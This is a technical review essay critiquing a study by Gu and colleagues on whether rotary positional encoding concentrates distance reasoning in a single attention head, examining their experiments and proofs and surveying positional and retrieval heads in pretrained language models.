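The researchers then applied RoPE to some of the heads and left the rest with no positional signal. If one head alone carried relative distance, a model with a few rotary heads should perform about as well as a model with 16. The first version of the study describes distance accuracy with a handful of rotary heads as "below-near-optimal", which seems to mean that the models fell short, and reports that counting suffered too.

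If they did, the rotary heads that seem unnecessary in the finished model must have contributed something. They may have helped only during training, by giving the network more chances to start with a well-placed head. Or they may share a function in a way that removing one head at a time doesn't reveal.

Both versions of the study include the same plots for models with 2, 3, 5, 6, 13 and 15 rotary heads, and the same observation that the dominant head was sometimes in the second or third layer and that in some cases the first layer had none. The final version adds the complete head-by-head results for fully rotary models, from which Gu and colleagues conclude that RoPE "consistently" sends positional reasoning to one head in the earliest layers. That conclusion can hold only for the fully rotary models. The researchers also remark that the feed-forward layers affect positional information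 in a far more complicated way than they had imagined.

Their most successful attempt used multi-head latent attention (MLA), which they took from DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. Each MLA head computes one score from unrotated queries and keys and another from rotated ones, using separate learned matrices, and adds the two. With a single pair of entries and aligned vectors, the logit is

s₁ + s₂ cos(dθ)

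The first term lets the head match content at any distance, and the second makes the logit depend on distance. When the researchers built MLA into their six-layer model, no single head was essential to the distance task.

The MLA model scored 88.34 per cent on distance, about four points below the RoPE model, and 97.41 per cent on counting, 28 points above it. This is the study's best evidence that distance reasoning can work without a dominant head, because the MLA model, unlike the NoPE model, can do the task. But losing the pattern came with more errors on distance, where the rate rose by more than half, from 7.4 per cent with RoPE to 11.7 per cent with MLA.

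The comparison changes more than the mixing of the two scores. MLA also compresses its keys and values into a representation of 128 numbers, and the study's settings list 16 "logical" heads but only 8 actual ones. The flat results could also come from two or three heads that compensate for one another's removal, in which case the function would still be fairly concentrated. Removing heads in pairs and larger groups would show how widely the function is spread across the MLA model's heads.

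The MLA result also limits how general the claim about multiplicative encodings can be, since MLA still rotates part of every query and key. In their preprint abstract, Gu and colleagues wrote that they had proved the pattern to be "inherent in multiplicative encodings". In their conference abstract, they more modestly described a "hidden bias" and a method for mitigating it, wording that fits the MLA result better.

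In a further experiment, the researchers removed position vectors, one layer at a time, from the activations, which are the token vectors as they pass from layer to layer. They concluded that multiplicative encodings suppress positional directions in the activations. RoPE's design makes this likely. Because RoPE puts no position into the token vectors, some head has to extract the distance before the feed-forward layers can use it. This is a good reason to expect a distance-measuring head early in a rotary model, but not to expect exactly one.

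### The argument from training and frequencies

In the final version of the study, Gu and colleagues argue that the deposit head is a training bias and not a module, starting with how it forms. Early heads compete for the positional signal, and one of them starts out, by chance, better aligned with the rotation. Once that head learns the link between content and distance, the other heads no longer receive the gradient, the error signal from which they could have learned the same link. The researchers call this a "winner-takes-all" dynamic and support it with a mathematical argument about gradients.

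Part of this explanation would apply to any encoding. Once a network predicts the distances correctly, its error is small, and none of its heads receives much gradient. The part specific to RoPE must explain why one head gets far enough ahead of the others before then.

The explanation is a plausible account of how the head arose, but a training bias can still produce a reusable part, as the connection cost did in simulations by Clune and colleagues.

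Gu and colleagues also argue that the head learns too little to count as a general positional component, because it relies on a narrow set of rotation speeds. They think this works efficiently on the training data but is fragile on other data. Each speed applies to one pair of entries, which has its own rows in the query and key matrices. If the rotation at one speed predicts the answer early in training, most of the gradient goes to the rows for that speed. Those rows grow, while the others remain undertrained. The researchers use this to explain the unusually large rows that others have found in rotary language models. The claim that training reaches only some of the speeds comes from *Fourier Position Embedding* (2025), by Ermo and colleagues. Gu and colleagues do not measure which speeds their deposit head uses.

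Oka, Saito and colleagues provide some independent support. They found that a high-norm band of rotary entries emerged consistently in several models, and that switching off the rotation in the slower entries had little effect on performance. The band's location depended on the length of the training sequences and on the rotary base, the number (usually 10,000) that sets the rotation speeds. Training thus appears to adapt rotary models to the distances that occur in the training sequences.

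But a part that measures distance well would also favour a few rotation speeds. In the small models of Gu and colleagues, the three slowest pairs turn by 0.4 radians or less over 127 tokens, so their cosines never fall below 0.92 and carry little information about distance. The fastest pair goes round about 20 times, so many different distances give it nearly the same cosine. The useful speeds lie in between. A head that works only for distances up to 127 tokens could still be a distance-measuring part that other tasks can use.

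### Adding up several distances

In the most relevant experiment, Gu and colleagues designed tasks that required the model to combine several distances, such as predicting the sum of the distances between several trigger words. If the deposit head is a reusable part, the network should be able to measure each distance with it and add the results. All the rotary models failed on sequences longer than those in training, even when their training accuracy was near-perfect. The researchers conclude that the head encodes a narrow mapping tied to the training data, and that the network can't recombine it.

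The paper gives no figures for this result, so a reader can't tell whether accuracy collapsed or declined moderately. The test also changes two things at once, because the models have to add up distances and the sequences are longer. The near-perfect training accuracy means that the models learned to produce the right sums for the training examples, whether by combining measurements or by memorising. They failed when the sequences grew, and a model that had to report only one distance might have failed at those lengths as well.

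The earlier calculation shows how this could happen even if the head worked perfectly. With 100 other tokens, a trigger word 10 places back received 35 per cent of the weight. With 200, it receives 21 per cent, the same as a trigger word about 61 places back in the shorter sequence. The head computes the same logit in both cases, but a feed-forward layer that learned to translate weights into distances on shorter sequences would now give the wrong answer. The experiment would record this as a failure of the head, even though the error was in the translation.

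Rotary heads can apply a positional rule to longer sequences than they were trained on when the task is simple enough. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) compares rotary and absolute encoding in a transformer with one layer, one head and no feed-forward network. The model sees a sequence of random tokens and has to name the one a fixed number of places before the end. It is trained on a range of lengths and tested on longer ones. The paper concludes that the model generalises with rotary encoding but memorises with absolute encoding.

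This task requires less precision than the one in the summing test. A head can look back a fixed number of places as long as it gives the right token more weight than the others. In the summing test, the network has to report an unknown distance, so it must use the exact size of the weight, which changes with the length of the sequence.

Gu and colleagues describe combining several distances as "architecturally challenging for standard Transformers", and compare it to other tasks on which transformers struggle, such as matching nested brackets. If transformers in general can't combine distances at new lengths, the failure of the rotary ones is weak evidence about the deposit head. To show that concentration causes the failure, the researchers would need a model that lacks the concentration and succeeds. The MLA model is the obvious candidate, because it measures single distances nearly as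 well as RoPE and has no indispensable head. The researchers acknowledged in the first version of the study that the link between the deposit pattern and failure at new lengths was theoretical and needed direct testing.

The summing test also seems to have used models trained on sums from the beginning, so it did not test whether an existing deposit head could be reused for a second task. A more direct experiment would take a model that has learned to report single distances, freeze its deposit head, and train the rest of the network to add distances at the same sequence lengths. A control model would go through the same training with its deposit head frozen at random values. If the first model learned the sums much faster, that would show the head is reusable.

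Recombination needs a stricter test, such as leaving certain pairs of distances out of the training sums. The network might see distances of 5 and 9 in many sums, but never in the same one. It would get 14 the first time it met that pair if it could measure each distance and add the two, but would fail if it had learned only particular combinations, even though the sequence was no longer than those in training.

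## The mathematical argument that multiplicative signals favour one head

Gu and colleagues also tried to derive the deposit head from the mathematics of rotary encoding. In the first version of the study, *Unpacking Positional Encoding in Transformers* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), they argued that multiplying content by position narrows a range of eigenvalues and so speeds up learning. The final version keeps this argument and adds one about gradients, in which rotary heads receive a useful training signal in the last layer and one head's lead then grows towards the first layer. If either argument held, multiplication itself would produce the concentration in one head. Neither holds as published, and the parts that are sound also apply to additive encodings.

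### From many rotation speeds to one

*Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* (2025) writes the rotary logit as a sum over a head's pairs of entries, each with its own rotation speed. If r numbers the pairs and d is the distance, then apart from the scaling factor

logit = Σᵣ |qᵣ||kᵣ| cos(φᵣ − dθᵣ)

Each pair has its own content match and its own positional kernel, which is the rotation it applies at each distance. Gu and colleagues replace all these kernels with a single representative rotation, and the eigenvalue argument depends on this replacement.

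To justify this, they treat each pair of entries as one complex number, so that rotating the pair becomes a multiplication. They then place the true sum between two simpler sums, each using a single angle for all the pairs, and conclude that some angle in between must give the true sum exactly. But complex numbers lie in a plane and have no order from smaller to larger, so "between" has no meaning here.

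The conclusion is also false. Suppose two pairs each match with strength 1, and at some distance one has not turned and the other has turned by 90 degrees. Two arrows of length 1 at right angles add up to an arrow of length about 1.41. Without rotation they add up to an arrow of length 2, and turning that combined arrow does not shorten it.

Gu and colleagues' formula also contains a smaller error. It multiplies the query by the key itself, whereas the standard version uses the key's mirror image (its complex conjugate). As printed, two identical arrows pointing straight up would have a match of −1 instead of 1. This is easy to correct, unlike the reduction to one kernel.

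### Does multiplication narrow the eigenvalues?

An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which the matrix stretches a particular pattern of inputs. Take a matrix for three tokens with 1 on the diagonal, ½ for neighbours and 0 in the other two corners. Its eigenvalues are about 1.71, 1 and 0.29. The matrix is Toeplitz, because its entries depend only on the distance between tokens, and a theorem by the mathematician Gábor Szegő gives the range of its eigenvalues for long sequences. The diagonals define a sum of waves, here 1 + cos ω. As the matrix grows, its eigenvalues fill the interval between this sum's minimum of 0 and maximum of 2.

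Gu and colleagues claim that multiplying such a grid, entry by entry, by a rotation kernel shortens the interval, but a kernel with a single rotation speed does not shorten it. A rotation of θ per token changes the wave to 1 + cos(ω + θ), which is the same curve moved sideways, with the same peak and trough. Their lemma also gives equality in this case.

If the angle per token varies with distance, as Gu and colleagues' single kernel allows, the interval can even grow. Their lemma correctly shows that the new wave never rises above the old peak. They infer that its full range, from peak to trough, can't grow either, but the trough can deepen by more than the peak falls. For example, the wave 2(1 + cos ω + cos 2ω) runs from −0.25 to 6. Adding a quarter-turn to the last term makes it run from −1.52 to 5.52, so the range widens from 6.25 to 7.04.

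A more limited claim is true for a symmetric grid rotated at a single speed. Logits are real numbers, so a rotary head uses only the real part of the product. Taking the real part averages the grid turned one way with the grid turned the other way, and the eigenvalues of this average can't fall outside the original range. In the three-token example, a quarter-turn per token removes the neighbours' entries, leaving only the diagonal, so all three eigenvalues become 1. The result extends to several speeds if every pair of tokens divides its content match among them in the same proportions. But the head then favours the same distances for every matching word, and loses the flexibility that distinguishes RoPE from an additive bias.

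This still doesn't show that multiplication is better than addition. Gu and colleagues compare the rotated grid with the unrotated one, but the relevant comparison is with the sum that an additive encoding produces. A learned bias could also narrow the range by cancelling part of the grid.

The step from eigenvalues to faster learning has a separate problem, because the optimisation theory that Gu and colleagues draw on concerns a different matrix from the grid of logits, and nobody has derived one from the other here. The theory's matrix describes the curvature of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If the loss is a simple bowl whose steepest curvature is ten times its shallowest, each step of gradient descent with the best fixed step size cuts the remaining error to at most 82 per cent of its previous value. If the ratio is a hundred, that limit rises to about 98 per cent.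 Gu and colleagues call their proofs "idealized" and acknowledge that they simplify the real training process.

Even if an encoding sped up learning, that would not favour one head. All 16 heads in a layer of their model use the same rotation speeds, so they would all learn faster.

Hengyu Li's *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) provides some evidence on whether eigenvalues shape a head's function or merely reflect it. Li studied the product of a head's learned query and key matrices in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. In rotary heads that attend to the previous token, a characteristic pattern of eigenvalues appeared with the behaviour, not before it. When Li blocked particular patterns in small two-layer models, the models still learned the same ability by another route, but more slowly. These results suggest that eigenvalues can affect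 how fast a head learns without determining what it becomes, although Li did not test the positional kernel itself.

### The seed for rotary heads

The second argument starts in the last layer. In each training example, the head looks back from one position for a target, the trigger word. The gradient for the target's logit measures how much the loss would rise if that logit rose slightly, and training moves the logit in the opposite direction. For softmax attention,

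gradient = A(Λ − Λ̄)

A is the attention weight on the target. Λ measures how much the loss would rise if the head's output contained slightly more of the target's value, and Λ̄ is the attention-weighted average of Λ over all tokens. The average is subtracted because extra attention to one token has to come from the others. If A is 0.25, Λ is −0.8 and Λ̄ is −0.2, the gradient is −0.15. Attending to the target then lowers the loss more than attending to the average token, so training raises the target's logit.

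Gu and colleagues add up these gradients over all the examples with the same distance, and call a positive total a seed. In their Proposition 6.1, they assume that Λ is at least some positive number η in every example, and conclude that the total per example is at least

aη − Cχ

Here a is the smallest attention weight on the target in those examples, and C is an upper limit on the size of Λ. The quantity χ measures how sharply the head focuses. It is the square root of the sum of the squared attention weights, at the position where this is largest. The seed exists if aη exceeds Cχ.

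The proof of Proposition 6.1 does not use RoPE's rotation. Position affects the gradient through the attention weights, and a T5 bias or an ALiBi penalty also changes those weights. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the same gradient formula for a single head with no positional encoding. Any result the proposition establishes for RoPE therefore also holds for the encodings that RoPE is supposed to differ from.

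The sign is also reversed. A positive gradient means that more attention to the target would increase the loss, so the seed as defined would train the head to attend less to the trigger word. As Agarwal and colleagues correctly state, scores fall where the gradient is positive and rise where it is negative. Reversing the sign in the assumption fixes the error.

A more serious problem is that the condition for a seed can never hold. The weight a is a single entry in a row of attention weights, so it can't exceed χ, which is at least as large as any entry. And η can't exceed C, because η is a lower bound on a quantity and C is an upper bound on the same quantity. The product aη is therefore never greater than Cχ, so the guaranteed seed is at most zero.

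This too can be repaired. In the line before the final bound, the attention weight multiplies both terms, but Gu and colleagues then drop it from the second. If the weight is kept in both terms, the condition becomes η > Cχ. When a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens, for example, each weight is 0.01 and χ is 0.1. The published condition would then require η to exceed 10C, which is impossible, while the repaired one requires it to exceed 0.1C. The repaired condition could well be met early in training, when attention is still diffuse.

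The repaired proposition gives a seed to any head that meets the condition. If all 16 heads in the layer meet it, all 16 receive one, so the proposition doesn't explain why a single head would win.

### The cancelling batch for ALiBi

Gu and colleagues intend Proposition 6.2 as the contrast. They construct a batch of examples in which an ALiBi head receives no overall signal. They assume that the query and key matrices send some direction t in the space of token vectors to zero, but the value matrix does not. They then build pairs of examples that differ in one token, which is x₀ + t in the first and x₀ − t in the second. Both examples have the same queries and keys, and ALiBi adds the same penalties to each, so their logits are the same. With a suitable x₀, the token's value in the second example is the negative of its value in the first. In their account, the two gradients then cancel.

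The same batch works against RoPE. A rotary head rotates the query and key after multiplying the token vector by the query and key matrices. Those matrices send t to zero, and rotating zero leaves it zero. Neither encoding rotates the values. The paired gradients might be −0.15 and 0.15 under ALiBi and −0.24 and 0.24 under RoPE, because the attention weights differ, but they cancel in both cases.

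The two propositions reach different results because they make different assumptions about Λ. Gu and colleagues assume for RoPE that Λ has the same sign in every example, but for ALiBi they build a batch in which it changes sign within each pair. An ALiBi head would receive the same kind of seed under the first assumption, and a rotary head would receive none with the second batch.

The construction also has gaps. It reverses the value at the position from which the head looks back, but the gradient for the target depends on the target's value and on the average over all tokens. The experimenter would have to reverse those values too, without changing the error signal that comes back from the output. The direction t must also leave every head's queries and keys in the layer unchanged, because a change in any head's attention would alter that error signal. In the networks of Gu and colleagues,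 t is a vector of 256 numbers, and each head's query and key matrices together impose 32 conditions on it. Many nonzero vectors satisfy the conditions for one head, but sixteen heads impose 512 conditions, which normally only the zero vector satisfies. Someone might find a better construction, but any that leaves the queries and keys unchanged will also cancel the signal for RoPE.

Gu and colleagues also explain the contrast informally. They liken RoPE's effect on the gradient to a wave that resists cancellation, and ALiBi's to a straight line that a symmetric spread of distances can cancel. But the comparison could equally support the opposite conclusion, because a cosine takes both signs and averages to zero over a full cycle, while ALiBi's penalty is negative at every distance above zero.

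### How a lead is supposed to grow through the layers

Theorem 6.1 follows the gradient from the last layer back to the first. At each layer, Gu and colleagues divide it into a useful part, which points in the directions associated with the seeds, and everything else. They argue that the ratio of the useful part to the rest is multiplied at each layer by at least

γ = (1 + β)(1 − α)/(1 + α)

The number α allows for distortion by the rest of the layer, which may shrink the useful part by a factor of 1 − α and enlarge everything else by a factor of 1 + α. The number β is the gain from attention. If γ is above 1 at every layer, the useful part grows exponentially with the number of layers and is largest at the bottom of the network. The theorem would therefore explain why the deposit head forms early.

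But γ exceeds 1 only if β is greater than 2α/(1 − α). The table shows the effect in a six-layer network with α = 0.1, where the gradient takes five steps from the last layer to the first.

| Gain β | Factor per layer γ | Guaranteed factor after five layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.06 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 2.78 |

With an α of 0.3, β would have to exceed 0.86. Gu and colleagues prove only that β is not negative, and they report no measurements of either number. If the factor is below 1, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the useful part grows, though it need not shrink, since γ is only a lower limit.

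Gu and colleagues support β with a lemma about softmax. It shows that a signal aimed at the target's logit stays at least as strong there as the side effects it causes on the other logits. The two can be equal in size. For example, if two tokens share the attention equally, a signal of 1 aimed at one becomes 0.25 there and −0.25 at the other. Gu and colleagues then tie the size of β to the strength of the seeds, but the seed strength guaranteed in the published version is never above zero.

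The theorem also doesn't follow from the lemma for a single layer. The lemma states that the ratio after each layer is at least γ, whatever the incoming gradient. In the theorem, Gu and colleagues instead use the statement that the new ratio is at least γ times the old one, which, unlike the lemma's bound, compounds across layers. With γ at 1.23, the lemma would guarantee a ratio of 1.23 at every layer, while the theorem multiplies the ratio by 2.78 over five layers. Taken literally, the lemma can't be right either, because for some incoming gradients none of what leaves the layer is useful.

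Even if all of these problems could be fixed, the theorem would show only that information about distance reaches the early layers strongly, not that one head there captures it. Gu and colleagues try to bridge this gap by applying the same growth factor to the two leading heads and concluding that the margin between them grows. If the heads receive 6 and 4 units of the signal and both amounts double, the margin grows from 2 to 4, but the first head still has 60 per cent of the total. And because AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, adjusts each update to the typical size of recent gradients, a uniform increase in the signal has little effect on how fast either head learns.

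The argument also works only if one head is already ahead, and it treats heads with the same number in different layers as the same head. The third head in layer six has no special connection to the third head in layer one, since each has its own matrices and the numbering is arbitrary. A lead in the last layer therefore doesn't pass to any particular head in the first layer.

If an initial lead is enough, ALiBi should be a good candidate for concentration in one head. Press and colleagues gave its heads fixed slopes, so even before training, some heads are far better suited than others to distances of up to 127 tokens. Rotary heads all start with the same rotation speeds, so any lead has to come from their random initial weights.

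Finally, Theorem 6.1 describes growth across layers at a single point in training, but competition between heads happens over thousands of training steps. The theorem has no equation for how a head's share changes as the weights change, so it can't show that the leading head's advantage grows.

### A race that doesn't need rotation

The idea of a race is still plausible, and other researchers have analysed versions of it more carefully. Agarwal and colleagues describe a feedback loop inside a single head. When a token's value helps to reduce the error at some position, the head attends more to that token from that position. The extra attention gives the error there more weight in the next update of the token's value, which makes the value even more helpful at that position. This explains how a head can sharpen a small initial preference, but the analysis includes only one head, so it doesn't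 cover competition between heads.

*Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) examines competition in mixture-of-experts models, where a router divides the input among several subnetworks called experts. In a simplified model, the expert that receives more of the input learns faster, and the router shifts input towards whichever expert has the lower loss. With two experts, a slightly larger initial share is enough for one to end up with all the input, provided that it doesn't begin with less skill. The log-odds of routing to that expert grow at a rate equal to the difference in loss. If that difference stayed at 0.1 for 50 units of time, the expert's share would grow from 51 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

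This model has no positional signal, so a winner-takes-all race can't depend on multiplying content by position. But the result is only an analogy for the deposit head and doesn't explain it, because attention heads have no router. They all process every token and their outputs add up, so one head can weaken another's training signal only by reducing their shared error.

A proof about an actual transformer undermines the idea that concentration needs a multiplicative signal. In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) trained a model with two attention layers on sequences in which each token depends on certain earlier tokens. The first-layer heads ignore content and use only a learned additive bias for each distance. They proved that training drives each useful head towards a single distance. If each token depends on only one earlier token, one first-layer head ends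 up copying that token and the others have a negligible effect on the output.

Their proof also assumes a large initial lead. With three heads and a window of three tokens, the stated condition puts almost 99 per cent of each head's attention on its preferred distance before training begins. The proof therefore shows that training completes the specialisation and selects the useful heads, but not how the heads came to prefer different distances. Gu and colleagues' theorem has the same limitation. If an assumed lead is acceptable in an argument that RoPE favours one head, it is equally acceptable here, where the signal is additive.

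*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) notes that earlier proofs about such mechanisms left out RoPE, and gives one that depends on the rotation. It studies heads that attend at a fixed distance, which appear as diagonal stripes in a plot of the attention weights. The proof assumes two conditions found in trained language models: queries and keys are nearly the same for all tokens, and the faster rotations dominate. It then shows that the stripes emerge as a shallow transformer is trained under these conditions. But when all tokens have the same query and key, the logit depends only on distance, and a learned additive bias could produce the same stripes. The proof therefore establishes that rotation can lead to positional heads, but Gu and colleagues need a stronger result.

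A proof that multiplication favours one head would have to start models with both encodings from random weights, without assuming that any head is ahead, and train them on the same data with the same optimiser. It would track each head's share of the distance computation during training and show that the largest share ends up higher under RoPE, even when both models reach the same accuracy. Some step would have to fail when a bias replaces the rotation, and the proof would have to keep the separate rotation speeds, since they let one head treat different words differently. The stronger claim, that only multiplicative signals produce a dominant head, would require ruling out every additive scheme, since a single additive model with a dominant head would refute it.

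## Positional heads in pretrained language models

Gu and colleagues found their deposit head in networks that had about a hundred heads and learned a single artificial task. A language model with seven billion parameters has around a thousand heads and has to predict every kind of text. Large rotary models have positional heads in several layers, and recalling one fact from far back in a text can take dozens of heads. This would not be expected if rotary encoding tended to push positional work into one head. The clearest case of an encoding determining which head does what is ALiBi, which is additive.

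### Heads that look a fixed distance back

Some heads in trained models attend to tokens based on their position, regardless of what the words are. In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, Barbero and colleagues found a first-layer head in which every token attends to itself and another in which every token attends to the one before it. These two stood out among the layer's 16 heads because they relied on the fastest position-encoding rotations, which most of Gemma's heads hardly use.

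Barbero and colleagues' proof that a single NoPE head can't form either pattern uses a text that repeats one token. All the keys are identical, so a head without a positional signal has to give every copy the same weight. The proof doesn't cover a whole NoPE network, where earlier layers can use the causal mask to make the copies differ.

A rotary head avoids the problem by making all its keys point the same way and turning each query by one step, so that it lines up with the key one place back. One pair of entries isn't quite enough, because even the fastest pair, which turns by one radian per token, has almost completed a circle six tokens further back, and its cosine has risen to 0.96. The next three pairs in a Gemma head turn slightly more slowly, and their cosines at that distance are 0.77, 0.46 and 0.12. All four cosines equal 1 at one token back, so their sum has a clear peak there.

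It is unclear why a model would need a head in which tokens attend to themselves, because each layer already passes on a token's representation alongside whatever the heads add. Barbero and colleagues left the question open and suggested that the head might be a training "bug". So a head can have a very clean pattern without any obvious use.

*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* describes a more systematic search. A head counted as slash-dominant if tokens gave, on average, at least 10 per cent of their attention to the token a fixed number of places back, measured on 500 long documents, each cut to 6,000 tokens. Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B all have such heads for distances between zero and four tokens. In Qwen, the example heads for distances of zero, one and two are in different layers (18, 21 and 1 respectively).

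The number of slash-dominant heads depends on the cut-off. A much lower cut-off includes heads that favour tokens more than a thousand places back, but these heads give those tokens only about 0.1 per cent of their attention. Evenly spread attention would give them about 0.04 per cent, so it would be an exaggeration to say that these heads specialise in one long distance.

The evidence for the short-range heads is more convincing. When the researchers replaced the documents with random tokens, most of these heads kept more than half of their score, and many scored higher than before. The words hardly matter because the queries or keys, before rotation, are nearly the same for every token. In each model, a single direction accounts on average for more than 90 per cent of the squared size of either the queries or the keys.

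In the first layer, this uniformity has different causes in different models. In Gemma and Llama, all token vectors share a component in one direction, which the heads' matrices pick out. Qwen adds a learned constant to every query and key, and in these heads the constant is large enough to outweigh the differences between words.

The researchers also switched off the rotation in a few pairs at a time. This weakened the pattern most for fast pairs and least for slow ones. All these experiments measure where the heads attend, not how the model performs without them, so an ablation could still show that one of the heads is indispensable.

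Barbero and colleagues tested whether a model needs the fastest rotations. They trained models with two billion parameters from scratch and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On Wikipedia text, full RoPE scored 4.463, NoPE scored 4.859, and a model without rotation in the fastest quarter of its pairs scored 4.459. On a second dataset, this partly rotated model did slightly worse than full RoPE, at 6.468 against 6.443.

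That model lacked the fast rotations that Gemma's positional heads rely on. Its fastest remaining pair turned by about 0.1 radians per token, which lowers the cosine by only 0.005 one token away from the peak. Such a pair would need an unrotated match of about 600 to separate the logits of neighbouring tokens by 3. The model probably tracked nearby tokens in some other way, perhaps using the causal mask, or tracked them less precisely. Either way, retraining almost fully made up for the loss of the fast rotations, so predicting text doesn't require heads that use them.

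### Position and content pull apart

Most heads aren't purely positional. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) scored every head in several Gemma, Qwen and Llama models as positional or symbolic. Their prompt listed 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red" and then asked about one of the people. They swapped statements and checked whether the attention stayed in place (positional) or moved with the statements (symbolic).

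A head can be both completely positional and completely symbolic only if it attends to everything equally. If its logit stays the same when the word in a given place changes, and also when a word moves to a different place, then every word in every place must have the same logit. Urrutia and colleagues proved a version of this for heads that are nearly positional and nearly symbolic.

Urrutia and colleagues found that in a Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters, heads in early layers tended to be positional and heads in late layers symbolic. Symbolic behaviour was associated with slow rotations and positional behaviour with faster ones. At the very fastest speeds, some heads scored high on both, meaning that they spread their attention almost evenly. This seems to conflict with what Barbero and colleagues saw in Gemma 7B, where positional heads rely on those same speeds. The difference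 probably arises because Urrutia and colleagues averaged the attention over each statement. A statement is about six tokens long, and a pair of dimensions that turns by one radian per token goes almost full circle over that length, so the average would hide a preference for any one token.

A single head can also combine positional and content-based behaviour. One head in layer 12 scored high for both, because most of its strength lay in slow pairs but some lay in faster ones. In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues describe a head that makes a token attend to an apostrophe only if the apostrophe comes immediately before it, as it does for the "m" in "I'm". The head appears to use its fastest pairs to recognise an apostrophe in that position. When there isn't one, the head attends to the marker at the start of the text. If one head can combine a condition on content with a condition on position,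 then the term "positional head" describes what a head mainly does more than it identifies a separate kind of head.

To test whether rotation speed affects what a head can do, Urrutia and colleagues trained tiny models with one layer, one head and a single speed. One task was to return the symbol at a stated position, and another was to find an earlier symbol and return the number attached to it. Slow rotation ruined performance on the positional task, and fast rotation ruined it on the lookup task. The positional task also has an upper limit on rotation speed. With 100 tokens, a pair that turns by more than 3.6 degrees per token completes a circle before the end, so two different positions begin to look alike.

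In a further task, the model had to give the number attached to the most recent occurrence of a repeated symbol. No single rotation speed was enough, but a head with one unrotated pair and one slowly rotating pair solved it. The researchers could therefore control what these small models learned to do by choosing the speeds. They did not set the speeds in the pretrained models, where the evidence linking speed to behaviour is still correlational.

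There is a theoretical reason to expect heads to divide tasks between them more as texts get longer. For a head to tell neighbouring tokens apart, RoPE must rotate queries and keys noticeably from one position to the next, but over a long distance this rotation can reverse which of two keys scores higher for a query. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) quantifies this trade-off for a single head and finds that the room for both distinguishing neighbours and keeping the ranking of keys stable shrinks as the context grows. Gu and colleagues used sequences of at most 128 tokens, so one head in their networks could more easily do both.

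The training data may also matter. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) relates the rotation speeds a model uses to the range over which tokens in its data depend on one another. A network trained only to report distances up to 127 deals with one such range, but ordinary text has many, from the previous letter of a word to the first chapter of a book, and no single speed suits them all.

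### Recalling one fact takes dozens of heads

Retrieval heads copy information from far back in a text to the place where the model needs it. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) looked for them in four models with seven or eight billion parameters that use rotary position embeddings (RoPE). Bayram hid a random five-character passphrase in a long book extract and asked the model for it at the end. A head counted as a retrieval head if the token it attended to most just before the answer was part of the passphrase in more than 10 per cent of cases.

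Between 4 and 9 per cent of heads met this standard, with 42 in LLaMA-2 and 87 in OLMo-2. When Bayram zeroed all 87 in OLMo-2, the model went from recalling every passphrase to recalling none. Zeroing 87 other heads chosen at random had no effect. In Qwen2.5, removing 58 retrieval heads lowered recall only to 58 per cent, so the remaining heads still supported much of the recall.

This is a single dissociation, though Bayram calls it a double one, because the random heads served only as a control on the same task. The control does show that losing 87 heads doesn't always make OLMo-2 collapse.

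Bayram then made smaller cuts to find out which rotation speeds the retrieval heads need. In OLMo-2's 30 strongest retrieval heads, zeroing the slowest 32 of each head's 128 entries reduced recall to 18 per cent, while zeroing 32 random entries left it at 98 per cent. Zeroing only 16 slow entries reduced recall to 89 per cent, but had no effect when Bayram did the same to other heads in the same layers. This smaller cut raised perplexity on ordinary text by less than 1 per cent in OLMo-2 but by 10 per cent in Qwen2.5, so the slow entries in Qwen2.5 serve other purposes too. The retrieval heads' reliance on slow entries fits the division that Urrutia and colleagues found, since looking up a passphrase depends on content and should work at any distance.

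Making the same cut in a single head never changed OLMo-2's recall. This cut isn't equivalent to removing the head, but altering many heads at once gives a better idea of how widely the task is spread across a model's heads. The table shows how much more recall two other models lost when Bayram zeroed slow entries rather than fast ones.

| Model | Share of detected retrieval heads altered | Extra recall lost, in percentage points |
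|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30% | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50% | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 97.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 31% | 0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 62% | 22.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 69 |

With nearly a third of the heads impaired, both models recalled the passphrase almost as well as before. An experimenter who removed heads one at a time would probably have concluded that none of them mattered. The damage grows with the number of heads impaired, as one would expect if many heads carry overlapping copies of the same ability. In Gu and colleagues' networks, by contrast, removing one head was enough to do the damage.

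It is also hard to say which heads belong to this group. When Bayram used a stricter detector, which checks whether the model attends to the passphrase while writing it out, the two detectors' lists for Qwen2.5 shared only 22 per cent of their combined heads. During OLMo-2's training, the number of retrieval heads stayed near 100 for the first two trillion tokens and then jumped to between 300 and 449, which looks like the abrupt transitions that Barez and colleagues list as a sign of a mechanism. But the finished model had only 87. Either most of the new heads later lost the role, or the count depends heavily on how it is measured.

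Bayram did not find that RoPE generally prevents or degrades retrieval heads. Raising the rotary base slows the rotations, and the models with higher bases had more retrieval heads. But the models also differed in data and design, and all used RoPE, so the comparison can't show what another encoding would have done.

RoPE does seem to cause a different kind of concentration, inside the heads. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports extremely large numbers in particular entries of the queries and keys, but not the values, across a range of language models. Disrupting these numbers harmed the models' use of information in the prompt. Jin and colleagues traced the pattern to RoPE and saw it from the first layers onwards. Their explanation is plausible because RoPE rotates queries and keys but not values.

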